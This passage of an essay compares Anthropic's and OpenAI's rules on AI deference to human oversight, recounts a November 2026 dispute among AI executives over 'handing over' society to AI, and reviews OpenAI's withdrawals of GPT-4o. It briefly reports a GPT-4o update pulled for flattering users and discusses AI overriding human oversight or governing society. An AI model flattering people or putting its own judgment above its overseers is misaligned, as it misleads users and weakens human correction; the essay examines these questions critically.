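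In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues say Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight of AI "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They argue that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. For the current period of AI development, they rank not undermining oversight above Claude's broader ethics, though they say this doesn't mean blind obedience or doing whatever an individual user says.

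OpenAI reaches a similar position for different reasons. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI says it takes this approach because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An AI built this way could override the riders because the council told it to, but not on the ground that the new buses are good for humanity.

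OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On that standard, correcting a rider openly is much better than steering her. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

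Both companies would therefore stop the town's AI from resisting the council. That protects the riders only as far as the council listens to them. A critic in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that Anthropic's constitution takes a Western, liberal view by treating the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. The critic also objects that it often leaves Claude to weigh competing values for itself. Much of what people in the town lost was shared, and shared things are hard to protect by respecting each person's choices separately.

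### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" that machines will take over as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture on 18 November as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

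In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes someone at a large AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. His resignation resembles that of Elster's fox, except that he is helping to bring about the outcome he has resigned himself to.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice", it was "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports.

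Neither named Anthropic, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described their remarks as aimed at views common inside that company. Her sources told her that some employees there think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She noted that he had also spoken of "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people make worse decisions.

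On the day her article appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios, which published both articles, stood by its reporting.

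Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. But Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other leaders at Anthropic.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argued that a legitimate democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such a technology at all. He also discussed an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. He considers such exercises little more than market research because the company decides what to do with the answers. The same criticism would apply to any developer that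 consults the public on these terms, and to a town that surveys its riders but lets the AI decide what their answers mean.

The executives' public positions are closer to each other than the argument suggests. They all say people should stay in charge, while selling systems that take over more and more work. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI anyway. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no worked-out alternative to a handover, and that the only less bad option he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

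Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is sensible, but with the buses one easily becomes the other. Working out a timetable for 40 buses is a task, but whoever does it also decides that the cleaners will walk further so that office workers can arrive earlier, which is governing. The argument from self-driving cars doesn't help here. Practically everyone in a car wants to arrive uninjured, so injury figures go a long way towards settling who should drive. The bus riders disagree about what a bus is for, and a better safety record or a faster average journey doesn't settle which of them is right.

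### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, twice

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Users protested at once, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they liked its warmth. Some described losing it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. He also worried that some users might feel better after talking to a chatbot that was nudging them away from their longer-term well-being. He had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering. If people like a model because it flatters them, their affection is weaker evidence that it serves them well. But flattery is no reason to dismiss a novelist who preferred the model's prose,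 or a user whose tested prompts no longer worked.

OpenAI first overrode its users by accident, since it seems not to have expected the complaints. It then deferred to them. In later versions of GPT-5, it offered more warmth and more control over tone to try to change the conditions behind the complaint. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so even though many users still objected.

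One of its reasons was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure has the same weakness as other evidence from use, because only paying subscribers could choose the model, and they had to pick it over the default. If, say, 5% of all users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. With hundreds of millions of users, it would also be several hundred thousand people. A small share is a fair argument about the cost of keeping an old model running, but it doesn't measure how much those people lost.

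People at OpenAI made these decisions, not an AI. A company is generally entitled to withdraw a product, but OpenAI could have handled the second withdrawal better. In August Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o, and users got 15 days. OpenAI could have set a review date when it restored the model, said what would count as a reason to keep it, and asked outside researchers to study how users fared with and without it.
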